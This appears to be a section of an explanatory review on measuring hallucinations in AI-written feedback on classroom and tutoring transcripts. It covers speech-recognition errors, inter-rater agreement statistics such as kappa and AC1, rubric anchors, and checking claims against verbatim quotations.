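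### What the transcript leaves out

Some claims are much easier to support from words alone than others. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's labels with human annotators' labels using F1, which is 1 if the model marks exactly the sentences the humans marked and 0 if there is no overlap.

| What GPT-5.1 looked for | F1 |
|---|---|
| A question | 0.947 |
| Off-task talk | 0.817 |
| A mathematical claim | 0.757 |
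| Talk about understanding | 0.700 |
| A suggested next step | 0.631 |
| Disagreement with another student | 0.473 |

Questions are usually recognisable from their wording, but disagreement often depends on tone and on what the other student meant. The annotators found that some labels required knowing what a student was pointing at. For example, one line in the transcripts reads "But I subtract th-, that, that to that", which is hard to understand without seeing the page.

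Some kinds of talk were also rare, which makes them harder to label well, so missing sound and gesture don't explain all of the differences. The scores probably overstate performance a little, because the researchers revised the definitions and corrected human labels after examining errors in the same data.

*Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers compared ratings from eight models with those of certified observers for 12 videos of primary-school lessons. Agreement was moderate at best, and no model was consistently reliable across all aspects of teaching. An exploratory analysis of the models' explanations found that the models tended to rely more on explicit words than on context. A comment about how many questions a teacher asked is therefore probably more reliable than one about the mood in the room.

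Silence is especially easy to misinterpret. In the class that Santos-Deonizio and colleagues observed, the teacher often asked students not to talk for three to five minutes. One boy, Carlos, rarely spoke but worked diligently on paper. A model given only the spoken words might write that Carlos was disengaged. The transcript doesn't support that claim, because it would look the same whether he was working quietly or doing nothing.

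A rater can also have more information than the model did. Jia and colleagues labelled a comment about small font as a hallucination. The model's input contained nothing about fonts, but anyone who opened the original project report could have confirmed the comment. A rater who watches a video of a tutoring session faces the same problem. If the tutor drew a fraction bar without mentioning it, "the tutor drew a fraction bar" is true, but a model that received only the transcript had no basis for writing it.

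Raters can avoid this by first recording whether the claim is faithful to the exact text the model received. They should consult the video or audio only after that, and record separately whether the claim is true.

### When the transcript is wrong

Gaps that a transcriber marks can also lead to unsupported claims. Wang and Demszky found that GPT-3.5 overinterpreted the marker "[inaudible]". From a line containing only that marker, it inferred that the student's response was inaudible, which "may make them feel ignored or unimportant". But the marker shows only that the transcriber couldn't make out the words, and the teacher may have heard them.

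Wang and Demszky therefore used only transcripts in which fewer than 10% of student contributions contained the marker. Their rates of unfaithful feedback, 22% and 29%, come from these relatively clean transcripts. The same model would probably have done worse on the noisier ones.

Gaps in a transcript are harder to notice when they aren't marked. Hill and colleagues report that classroom microphones often failed to pick up students. Speech-recognition software can also leave out words that were recorded. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that Whisper omitted 4.1% to 4.6% of the words in recordings of older people speaking spontaneously, especially signs of hesitation. A comment that a student "answered without hesitation" could look well supported because the software had deleted every "um".

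Transcription software can also add words that nobody spoke. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short audio segments through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were controls. In 187 segments (1.4%), at least one of the two transcripts contained invented phrases. After the words "pick the bread and peanut butter", one transcript added an instruction about softened butter, while the other added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship.

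Whisper invented text for some segments in only one run, so the rate per transcript was about 1.2%. The segments averaged ten seconds, so at that rate a half-hour session would contain about two pieces of invented text. This estimate is probably too high for later versions, because by December 2023 Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. But the original count missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

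Koenecke and colleagues tested services from five other companies on the 187 segments, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would have missed any segments where only another service failed.

Later work shows that the problem is wider. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech-recognition models, including three from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls. Every model invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. The researchers chose difficult clips on which the models disagreed, so those are not everyday rates.

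The invented words were often ordinary ones. "Good", "okay", "yeah" and "thank you" were among 13 words and phrases that all seven models invented. If the software inserted "Good" after the student's "Four twelfths" in line 2 of the tutoring transcript, the tutor would appear to confirm a wrong answer. Such insertions are hard to catch automatically. The best-scoring detector that Barański and colleagues tested on one version of Whisper found 58.5% of the affected clips, and almost half of the clips it flagged were false alarms.

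Pauses and background noise increase the risk that a speech model will invent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two newer speech models rarely invented content on the clearer recordings but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisier ones. Lessons contain both noise and silence, and a tutor who gives students time to think creates more silence.

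In one of Furst and Venkateshwaran's lectures, Whisper wrote "Elizabeth." 37 times in a row, and repetitions made up 6.4% of the segments. Such loops typically occurred during silence or classroom noise, or when students were too far from the microphone. After changing Whisper's settings and filtering out repeated lines, the researchers found only one loop in 39 lectures. However, their filter detects identical consecutive segments, so it would miss an invented sentence that appears once.

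A single invented sentence can cause more harm than a loop. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one conversation, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." If that had been a therapy session, a model could have criticised the therapist for not asking about the client's wife, and checking the criticism against the transcript would not have revealed that Whisper had invented her.

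Mistakes about who is speaking can have the same effect. If the software attributed line 8 of the fractions session to the tutor, the transcript would support the false claim that she gave the answer. Combining the verdicts from the transcript and the recording separates these cases:

| | The recording supports the claim | The recording contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The transcript supports the claim** | Faithful and true: the student first answered four twelfths | Faithful but false: the tutor gave the answer, according to a transcript with the wrong speaker in line 8 |
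| **The transcript does not support the claim** | Hallucinated but true: the tutor drew a fraction bar, which only the video shows | Hallucinated and false: the tutor gave the answer, although the transcript has the right speaker |

The tutor reads the same false accusation in both cells on the right. A better language model might prevent the error in the bottom cell, but the one in the top cell needs better transcription.

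Listening to every recording in full would be slow. Raters can save time by concentrating on claims that would count against the tutor and depend on only one or two lines. If the transcript has timestamps, a rater can check such a claim by listening to a few seconds of audio. To check a claim that something never happened, a rater has to listen to the whole recording, because words missing from the transcript could be anywhere in it.

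## How far do human raters agree?

When a transcript leaves room for interpretation, two careful people can give the same comment different hallucination codes. Wang and Demszky appear to be the only ones who have measured agreement on the faithfulness of written feedback on lesson transcripts, and their two teachers agreed only modestly more than chance would predict. On other material, agreement ranges from worse than chance to perfect. The figures depend so much on how the raters worked, and on how common hallucinations were, that comparing them directly is misleading.

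### Kappa on 100 comments

Suppose two raters each label the same 100 comments as faithful or hallucinated:

| | Rater B: faithful | Rater B: hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: faithful** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater A: hallucinated** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 comments, so their raw agreement is 90%. But if each had labeled 90 comments "faithful" and 10 "hallucinated" at random, they would still agree on 82% of comments on average. Both would choose "faithful" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and "hallucinated" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

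Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters close. With *A* for the observed agreement and *E* for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

If hallucinations are common instead, the raters might agree that 45 comments are faithful and 45 are hallucinated, and again split 5 and 5 on the other ten. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement drops to 50%. Kappa rises to 0.80 because the ten disagreements now account for 10 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, instead of 10 of 18.

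The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the first case, each rater flagged 10 comments, and the other rater agreed on only 5 of them. In the second, each flagged 50, and the other agreed on 45. This difference matters for finding hallucinations, but raw agreement doesn't show it.

Kappa becomes nearly useless when hallucinations are very rare. If two raters each flag a different one of 100 comments, they agree on the other 98 but get a kappa of −0.01. Rarity also makes kappa less precise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.73 for the kappa of 0.44 and 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80.

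Some researchers add a second statistic, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls much less when one label is rare. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination detection in Arabic and English, reports 0.82 for both AC1 and kappa when comparing a model's labels with a person's, and concludes that rare labels did not distort the result. In the first example above, AC1 would be 0.88 and kappa 0.44. A reader could not learn from either number alone that the raters agreed about only half of the comments each had flagged, so a study should also print the four counts.

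### Weighting a three-level scale

Plain kappa treats all disagreements on the none, partial and full scale equally, while weighted kappa gives larger penalties to ratings that are further apart. The penalty for "none" against "full" is twice the penalty for "none" against "partial" with linear weights, and four times with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' total penalty to the total expected by chance.

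In each of two hypothetical pairs, the raters agree on 80 of 100 comments. Every rater labels 70 comments "none", 20 "partial" and 10 "full".

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| "None" against "partial" | 14 | 6 |
| "Partial" against "full" | 6 | 0 |
| "None" against "full" | 0 | 14 |
| Plain kappa | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.77 | 0.30 |

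Plain kappa doesn't distinguish between the pairs of raters. The second pair's disagreement is clearly more serious, because one rater judged 14 comments entirely correct and the other judged the same comments entirely wrong. One of them may have opened the wrong transcript.

However, 0.77 overstates how well the first pair agreed. On 14 comments, one rater found a hallucination and the other found none, which is the distinction that matters most to a tutor. Quadratic weights penalize this disagreement only slightly. A study that uses them should also report unweighted kappa for "none" against all other ratings combined.

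### Feedback on lessons and on written reports

Wang and Demszky had both teachers rate about 20% of the 504 highlights and missed opportunities that GPT-3.5 wrote, using a scale of "yes", "somewhat" and "no". Kappa for faithfulness was 0.23 with linear weights and 0.36 with quadratic weights. It was lower for relevance (0.16 and 0.23) and higher for insight (0.32 and 0.37).

The increase under quadratic weights means that the teachers disagreed strongly less often than chance would predict, given how often they disagreed slightly. Even 0.36 is low, and with only about 100 shared responses, the true values could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

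The teachers agreed less about faithfulness than about insight, which is odd because insight sounds more subjective. The wording may be part of the reason, because the teachers had to say whether the response had an accurate "interpretation" of events, which can involve judging what the events meant. They might have agreed more if they had been asked only whether the events happened.

Wang and Demszky skipped calibration, in which raters first label some examples together and discuss them, because they wanted the teachers' unbiased perceptions. That was reasonable for learning what teachers think of feedback, but a poor way to measure hallucination. On relevance, one teacher mostly used the ends of the scale while the other spread ratings evenly across it, and a short practice session would probably have exposed this difference.

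The teachers divided the remaining responses between them, so whether a response counted as unfaithful depended partly on who read it. The published rates of 22% and 29% may still be roughly right if one teacher's strictness offset the other's leniency, but the labels on individual responses are much less reliable.

In a study by Jia and colleagues, two annotators judged whether each sentence of feedback on written project reports contained a hallucination, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.69. About 29% of the 1,430 sentences did contain one. If both annotators flagged about that share, their raw agreement was around 87%. If only 10% of the sentences had contained hallucinations, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.29.

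The kappa of 0.69 covers only sentences from the older of the two feedback systems in the study. Many of those sentences were probably similar, because they included five versions of the feedback on each of 50 reports. Jia and colleagues give no kappa for the newer system, or for classifying hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic. Their finding that one system contradicted the reports more often, while the other made more unsupported claims, depends on that classification.

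Raters in both studies found hallucinations in a similar share of the text, so the rarity of hallucinations can't explain the gap in agreement between 0.23 and 0.69. But almost everything else differed. The teachers rated whole responses on three levels against a lesson transcript, without practicing first. The annotators judged single sentences, yes or no, against a written report, and were told to ignore every other quality. These two studies aren't enough to tell which of the differences mattered.

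### From −0.09 to 1.0 in two rounds

*Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest improvement. Three language models wrote 100-word messages advising 66 secondary-school students on how to manage a reading and writing task. Coders looked for obvious hallucinations, defined as messages that broke the instructions in the prompt, so they checked the messages against the prompt rather than a transcript.

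The coders labelled some messages together and drafted a rubric. In a first test on 81 messages, kappa was −0.09. They discussed their disagreements and refined the rubric, and in a second test, also on 81 messages, kappa was 1.

Qian and colleagues report a kappa of −0.09, but the coders may still have agreed on most messages. If each coder had flagged seven messages and they had never flagged the same one, that kappa would correspond to 83% raw agreement. The paper doesn't give the counts, so this is only one possibility.

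The paper also doesn't state whether the coders relabelled the same 81 messages, and the message counts fit either answer equally well. Out of 594 messages, the coders went on to label "the remaining 432", which leaves 162, exactly twice 81. Those 432 covered 48 students, and nine messages for each of the other 18 students also makes 162. The coders could therefore have labelled a different set of 81 in each round, with nine students per set. But they also labelled some messages together at the start, so they may have used one set for practice and labelled the other twice.

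If the messages were the same, a perfect score mostly means that the coders remembered what they had decided, since they had just discussed every conflict. If the messages were new, the result is much stronger, because the refined rubric worked on cases they hadn't discussed. Even then, it shows only that the rubric worked for the two people who wrote it. A better test would be to give the rubric to someone who had missed the discussions.

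The second test also probably contained few hallucinations on which to compare the coders. They found 48 in the 432 messages of the final set, and at that rate only about nine of the test's 81 messages would have contained one.

The refined rubric also made agreement easier by naming errors that are simple to spot, such as mentioning an internal code like "O.T.2" or writing more than one paragraph. Its definitions probably became both clearer to raters and narrower, and either change can raise agreement.

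Second, the coders received labels and explanations from three runs of GPT-4 Turbo for each message, so two coders could agree because they both accepted the same suggestion. GPT-4 Turbo had also written a third of the messages. The coders flagged none of its 144 messages in the final set, but they flagged 29 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19 from Gemini Pro. GPT-4 Turbo may have made fewer mistakes than the other two models, but the design doesn't rule out that its suggestions missed its own mistakes. *CrossHallu* avoided this problem by hiding the model's label from its annotator.

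Qian and colleagues also had experts identify which study activities the same kind of message encouraged. The first test already gave a kappa of 0.88. The experts could not reliably distinguish reading the task requirements for the first time from rereading them later, so they merged the two categories. Merging is also a sensible last resort for a hallucination scale if raters still can't distinguish "partial" from "full" after revising the rules.

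### Which causes can be separated?

Studies of other tasks are useful when they keep most conditions the same. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares three kinds of invented figures in the same language model outputs, with 200 judgements of each kind. Kappa was 0.88 for overt figures, which stated an amount of money, 0.66 for less obvious but explicit ones, and 0.45 for implicit claims. Since the material and procedure were the same, the kind of claim probably caused much of the decline. Some of it could also come from rarity, if the three kinds weren't equally common.

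Finer categories also reduce agreement. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 answers that a model gave to Arabic questions. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for which of five broad types it was, and 0.80 for which of 22 narrow types. A study of feedback should therefore measure agreement separately for each distinction it reports, including the one between contradicted and unsupported claims.

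All three values are probably too high, because the second raters reviewed records that an expert had already labelled, and overruling a label takes more effort than leaving it alone. The decline from 0.92 to 0.80 is more informative than the values themselves, since the same procedure produced all three.

The definition of hallucination can matter more than any of this. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had language models label the same short answers to factual questions under different rules. A person had found hallucinations in 51% of one set of 300 answers. GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of them as hallucinated when the rule counted anything the reference answer didn't support, but only 59% when it counted contradictions and false details. A control experiment with a smaller model confirmed that the rule caused the change,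 not the length or layout of the prompt.

Human raters could disagree in the same way if one counts all unsupported claims as hallucinations and another counts only contradicted ones. Their kappa would be low, which would look like carelessness even if each rater applied their own rule perfectly.

Valjakka and colleagues' two human annotators both used the factual rule and had a written protocol with examples of difficult cases. They agreed on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), for a kappa of 0.81. Raw agreement was almost the same in the first worked example, but kappa was only 0.44. Kappa is higher here because 45% of the answers in their full set contained hallucinations, compared with 10% in the example.

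Training and a detailed manual don't guarantee a high kappa. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIVIA+, a dataset for which 18 annotators checked answers against reference articles. The annotators had two rounds of training with feedback on their mistakes, but on cases with three independent votes, agreement was only 0.46 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters. Those cases seem to come from the second stage of the work, after the researchers had removed several low-performing annotators.

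About 35% of the answers were hallucinated, so rarity does not explain the low agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect the length of the articles, which averaged 9,300 characters and reached 94,000. If so, transcripts would pose the same problem, since half an hour of steady talk comes to more than 20,000 characters. But the annotators also chose among four labels for each sentence, and the researchers had picked answers that differed a lot from the reference, which may have made the cases harder.

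At the other extreme, *Halluscoring 2026* reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 for two annotators who had the verified correct answer to each question, but no such answer exists for how a tutoring session went.

| Study | What the raters judged | Preparation or help | Share hallucinated | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Demszky | Comments on lesson transcripts | None | 22% to 29% | 0.23 linear, 0.36 quadratic |
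| Jia and colleagues | Sentences of feedback on written reports | Instructions to judge only hallucination | 29% | 0.69 |
| Qian and colleagues, first test | Study messages checked against a prompt | Joint practice, draft rubric | Not reported | −0.09 |
| Qian and colleagues, second test | Study messages checked against a prompt | Discussion, refined rubric | 11% in the final set | 1.00 |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers checked against long articles | Two rounds of training | 35% | 0.46 (Fleiss) |
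| Valjakka and colleagues | Short factual answers | Written protocol with difficult cases | 45% | 0.81 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Answers to questions in Arabic | Second raters reviewed existing labels | 45% | 0.92 |

There is fairly good evidence that implicit claims and finer categories lower agreement, and that changing the definition changes the labels. The effect of training is unclear. Agreement among the coders in the scaffolding study improved greatly, but their definition changed at the same time, while agreement among the trained annotators of TRIVIA+ stayed at 0.46 on a harder task.

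None of these studies isolates the effect of the unit of judgement on agreement. The gap between 0.23 and 0.69 suggests that raters may agree more easily on sentences than on whole comments, but testing this requires the same raters to label the same feedback both ways.

### Writing an anchor for the middle grade

An anchor is a rule, with an example, that tells raters when to use a grade. The middle grade needs one most, because raters may otherwise use it for trivial errors or for their own doubts. These anchors for the none, partial and full scale use the fractions session:

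| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least one checkable claim, and all of them are faithful | The student worked out that there are six eighths in three quarters. |
| Partial | At least one faithful claim and at least one hallucinated claim | The student noticed that the answer was too small. The tutor then drew a number line. |
| Full | At least one checkable claim, and all of them are hallucinated | The tutor gave the answer. Next time, wait a few seconds before you speak. |
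| Nothing to check | No checkable claims | Wait a few seconds before you speak. |

The last row keeps pure advice from counting as faithful. The example for "full" settles another likely dispute by showing that a false claim with advice attached is still a full hallucination, not a partial one.

Raters also need a rule for claims that are partly right. One option is to split a sentence wherever one part could be true and another false, then count a claim as hallucinated if any detail in it is wrong. Raters can record doubt separately by rating the difficulty of every task on three levels, as the TRIVIA+ annotators did. Researchers can then check whether disagreements are concentrated in the difficult cases.

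The manuals for the question-answering datasets include rules that would also work well for feedback on transcripts. Bekhouche and colleagues label an answer as hallucinated if its main point is right but its supporting evidence is wrong. Chen and colleagues accept paraphrases and simple calculations as supported, so "the tutor asked four questions" would count as supported even if the transcript never states the number. When several labels seem equally suitable, they tell annotators to choose "contradicted" over any other label and "not mentioned" over "supported".

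Researchers should then test the anchors on comments the raters haven't seen, with enough partial hallucinations to reveal a problem. If only 10% of comments are partly hallucinated, a test of 50 would contain about five. Deliberately adding more makes the test more informative but also tends to raise kappa, so researchers should report the proportions in the test.

### Settling disagreements without hiding them

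Raters should label independently, and researchers should calculate kappa before anyone discusses the results, because a kappa calculated after discussion measures how well the raters negotiate. Valjakka et al. and Bekhouche et al. both followed this procedure.

Bekhouche and colleagues returned disputed cases to the domain expert who had supplied the original label, so the expert was judging their own work. A third person who hasn't seen either label is a better judge.

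Chen and colleagues used votes instead. In the first stage, two annotators labelled each item. Two more joined if those two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. This concentrates effort on the difficult cases. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and even when two of them agreed, they were right only 89% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then gave each comment the strictest label that any of its sentences had received. Raters' mistakes therefore add up in a long comment, just as a model's errors do, because one wrongly flagged sentence gets the whole comment labelled unfaithful. They planned to release the sentence labels too, so that others can combine them differently.

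It is worth finding out why raters disagree before settling the dispute. The label needs correcting if one of them overlooked line 8, but if they applied different rules, the rubric needs correcting, along with every earlier label that the change affects.

Some disputes remain after both corrections. Suppose a comment on the fractions session claims that the tutor hinted the answer was wrong. The tutor's question, "Is four twelfths bigger or smaller than three quarters?" (line 3), could reasonably be read as a hint or as a routine check. Forcing a single label would make the data look more certain than the transcript allows, so the dataset should keep both labels and mark the claim as disputed.

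The published rate can also show this uncertainty. In the example with 100 comments, both raters flagged the same 5 comments, and 15 comments had a flag from at least one rater. Reporting "between 5% and 15%" is more honest than reporting the 10% that either rater alone would have found, and readers would struggle to work out that range from "10%, kappa 0.44".

### What a single coder can establish

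Han and colleagues introduced the none, partial and full scale in a study where one person coded all the comments. A single coder can show that a type of hallucination occurs. For example, anyone with the transcript can check that the negative self-talk described in the comment never happened, so a second coder would add little.

A single coder can also measure their own consistency by labelling some comments again a few weeks later, without looking at the first labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a version of this check in which annotators received five questions twice. Five repeats are too few for a precise estimate, but low consistency would be a clear warning. High consistency is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because a coder can misunderstand the rubric the same way every time.

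With a single coder, comparisons between systems are more reliable than the rates themselves. A strict coder will raise the rate for every system but may not change their ranking, provided the coder doesn't know which system wrote which comment. The ranking can still be wrong if the strictness affects one system more than the others. For example, a coder who treats general advice as hallucination will penalise whichever system gives the most of it.

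One coder's data cannot show whether someone else would assign the same codes. If one person finds a rate of 10%, another might find 5% or 20%.

A second annotator can label just a sample of the data. Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label all 900 answers and another label 300 of them, then used the first annotator's labels throughout. This adds a third to the work and gives readers a measured kappa. The shared sample has to be larger when hallucinations are rarer. In a study as small as Han and colleagues', the second annotator might as well label every comment.

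## Do quotations from the transcript make feedback easier to check?

To check a claim, a rater first has to find the relevant lines of the transcript. A model can make this search unnecessary by attaching a quotation or line number to each claim. Software can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript, which catches invented quotations with almost no effort. But a claim may be false even if its quotation is real, and a quotation can't show that something never happened.

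### From quotation to verdict

The method works like this:

1. The model writes each claim together with the words from the transcript that are meant to support it, ideally with a line number.
2. Software searches the transcript for those words.
3. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads the claim next to the quotation and decides whether the words support it.

The software needs a rule for what counts as a match. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a strict one, which keeps a quotation only if it is at least two words and eight characters long and appears unbroken in the source. The rule ignores differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. A model must then separately confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim.

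A minimum quotation length makes sense for documents, where a word like "right" could match almost anywhere. It suits tutoring less well, because students often answer in one word. In line 8 of the fractions session, the student's entire answer is "Six", which this rule would reject. If the quotation came with a line number, the software could look for "Six" in line 8 alone.

All four claims below are hallucinated, yet every quoted word is in the fractions session:

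| Claim | Quotation | What the rater finds |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor gave the correct answer. | "So it's seven eighths." (line 8) | Contradicted: the student is speaking |
| The tutor accepted the wrong answer. | "Okay." (line 3) | Contradicted: the tutor questions the answer in the same line |
| The tutor answered her own question. | "How many eighths are in three quarters? … So it's seven eighths." (lines 7 and 8) | Contradicted: the ellipsis hides a change of speaker |
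| The student had made the same mistake in an earlier session. | "I added the tops and I added the bottoms." (line 2) | Unsupported: the line has nothing to do with earlier sessions |

Better software would catch some of these. The minimum length would exclude "Okay", and a ban on ellipses would exclude the stitched quotation. Software could also flag any claim about the tutor that quotes only the student. It shouldn't reject such claims automatically, though. The claim that "the tutor got the student to explain" is true, and the best evidence for it is what the student said in line 6.

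The claim about the earlier session passes every one of these checks, so a rater still has to read it.

### Do models copy accurately?

Models often tidy up a quotation unless the prompt forbids it. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had models draft goals for children in special education from ten synthetic interviews. Each concern came with a quotation meant to be the parent's own words, but the prompt didn't require the model to copy them exactly.

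DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95.0% of its quotations exactly and Llama 4 Maverick 94.4%, compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. When Chen and Ou ignored punctuation, the figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini both rose to 59.4%. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a model invented something. The parent may have said much the same thing in slightly different words, so a rater should check the transcript before counting the quotation as a hallucination.

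Explicit instructions to copy exactly seem to help a lot. In a later study of medical questions that used such instructions, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations passed a somewhat looser check. The language and the task also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole improvement.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports that all of a model's quotations from research interviews could be traced to the original data, although the model had shortened some with an ellipsis. An earlier study of the same kind of work had suggested that its model's quotations were all fabricated.

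### Fourteen models and 222 medical questions

The most detailed test of the whole method uses medical guidelines instead of transcripts. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions of the kind a nurse might ask about heart disease or diabetes. GPT-4o mini had written the questions from sections of four US guidelines, so the guidelines were known to contain the answers. For each question, every model received the same retrieved sections. The models were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

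Zhang and colleagues split each answer into sentences and had a model pick out those that made a clinical claim. Each claim then went through a series of checks: whether it had a quotation, whether the quotation was in the cited section, and how far the quotation supported it. For the support check, a judge model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, and chose one of four verdicts:

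- **Fully supported:** the quotations support every point of the claim.
- **Partially supported:** they support some points but not all.
- **Not supported:** they support none of the points.
- **Contradicted:** they conflict with at least one point.

These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all the claims each one made:

| Model | Has a quotation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a further search |
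|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the 14 models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three were small models that often left out the quotation or misquoted. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, where a reader can't tell which one belongs to which claim.

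For the better models, nearly all the failures came at the last check, which tests whether the quotations fully support the claim. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately almost every time, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. The software check alone would have ranked it above GPT-5 mini on accurate quoting, but a reader using only the quotations could fully confirm twice as many of GPT-5 mini's claims as of Claude Opus 5's.

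Zhang and colleagues also report strict and lenient rates, which exclude claims without a verbatim quotation. Opus 5 had a strict rate (full support) of 37.8% and a lenient rate (at least partial support) of 99.7%. Both rates are correct but give opposite impressions of the same answers, so a study that reports only one leaves out most of the result.

Opus 5's 37.1% comes from the first of three runs, and the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. GPT-5.4 got 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%. The gap between the models is far larger than the variation between runs, but differences of a few points in the table mean little.

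### Where the support fell short

Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. The shares below pool all 14 models, and the examples apply the same idea to the fractions session:

| Type | What the claim does | Share of shortfalls | Example from the fractions session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that is not in the quotation | 87% | "The tutor had the student compare the fractions on a number line", quoting line 3 |
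| Strength inflation | Makes a statement stronger or more certain | 9% | "The tutor was delighted with the student", quoting "Good" from line 7 |
| Scope inflation | Applies a statement more widely | 4% | "The tutor always asks students for their reasons", quoting line 5 |
| Causal upgrade | Turns an association into a cause | Under 1% | "The tutor's question made the student see the mistake", quoting lines 3 and 4 |

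These additions can be small. In one, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the reason for taking it, but not when to start it.

Long claims are part of the problem, since each extra detail needs its own evidence. About half of Opus 5's claims with quotations were 35 words or longer, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But even among claims under 25 words, the quotations fully supported only 59.3% of Opus 5's claims, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

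A detail missing from the quotation may still appear elsewhere in what the model read. To check, Zhang and colleagues took the claims with unsupported additions and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search everything the answering model had read for text that supported the whole claim. It found such text for 316 of Opus 5's 345 cases, which raised the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had mostly relied on the guidelines and quoted too little of them.

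The higher figure is less certain than the lower one. Software confirmed that the newly found passages existed, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe anyone checking whether those passages supported the claims.

Two of the paper's authors checked the judge's verdicts on the original quotations by labelling 70 claims without seeing its answers. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85, and with the judge at 0.86 and 0.81. Whenever they disagreed with the judge, they gave the claim more credit than it had. Of the 30 claims that the judge had called partially supported, one annotator accepted four as fully supported and the other accepted five. If the same proportions held for Opus 5, its 37.1% would rise to about 45% to 47%, still far behind GPT-5.4.

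The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for a passage that supported every point of the claim, and full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The second wording is a better way to ask for quotations in session feedback. Another option is to tell the model to cut any detail it can't quote.

### What carries over to transcripts

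The order of the checks and the four verdicts would work just as well for feedback about a tutoring session, as would the distinction between a claim with too short a quotation and a claim with no basis in the source. The percentages would probably differ, because a guideline is much easier to quote than a conversation.

When feedback quotes a transcript, the judge needs the speaker's name and a few lines on either side. A judge who saw only "Six. So it's seven eighths" couldn't tell what the question was or who answered it, whereas a guideline recommendation usually makes sense alone.

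The judge also needs the surrounding lines to catch contradictions. In the guideline study, the judge found only two contradicted claims among 7,049 that had a verbatim quotation, but a judge who sees only the quotation can't notice a conflict with the next sentence. For example, "Okay" alone is compatible with the claim that the tutor accepted a wrong answer, and only the rest of line 3 shows that the tutor didn't accept it.

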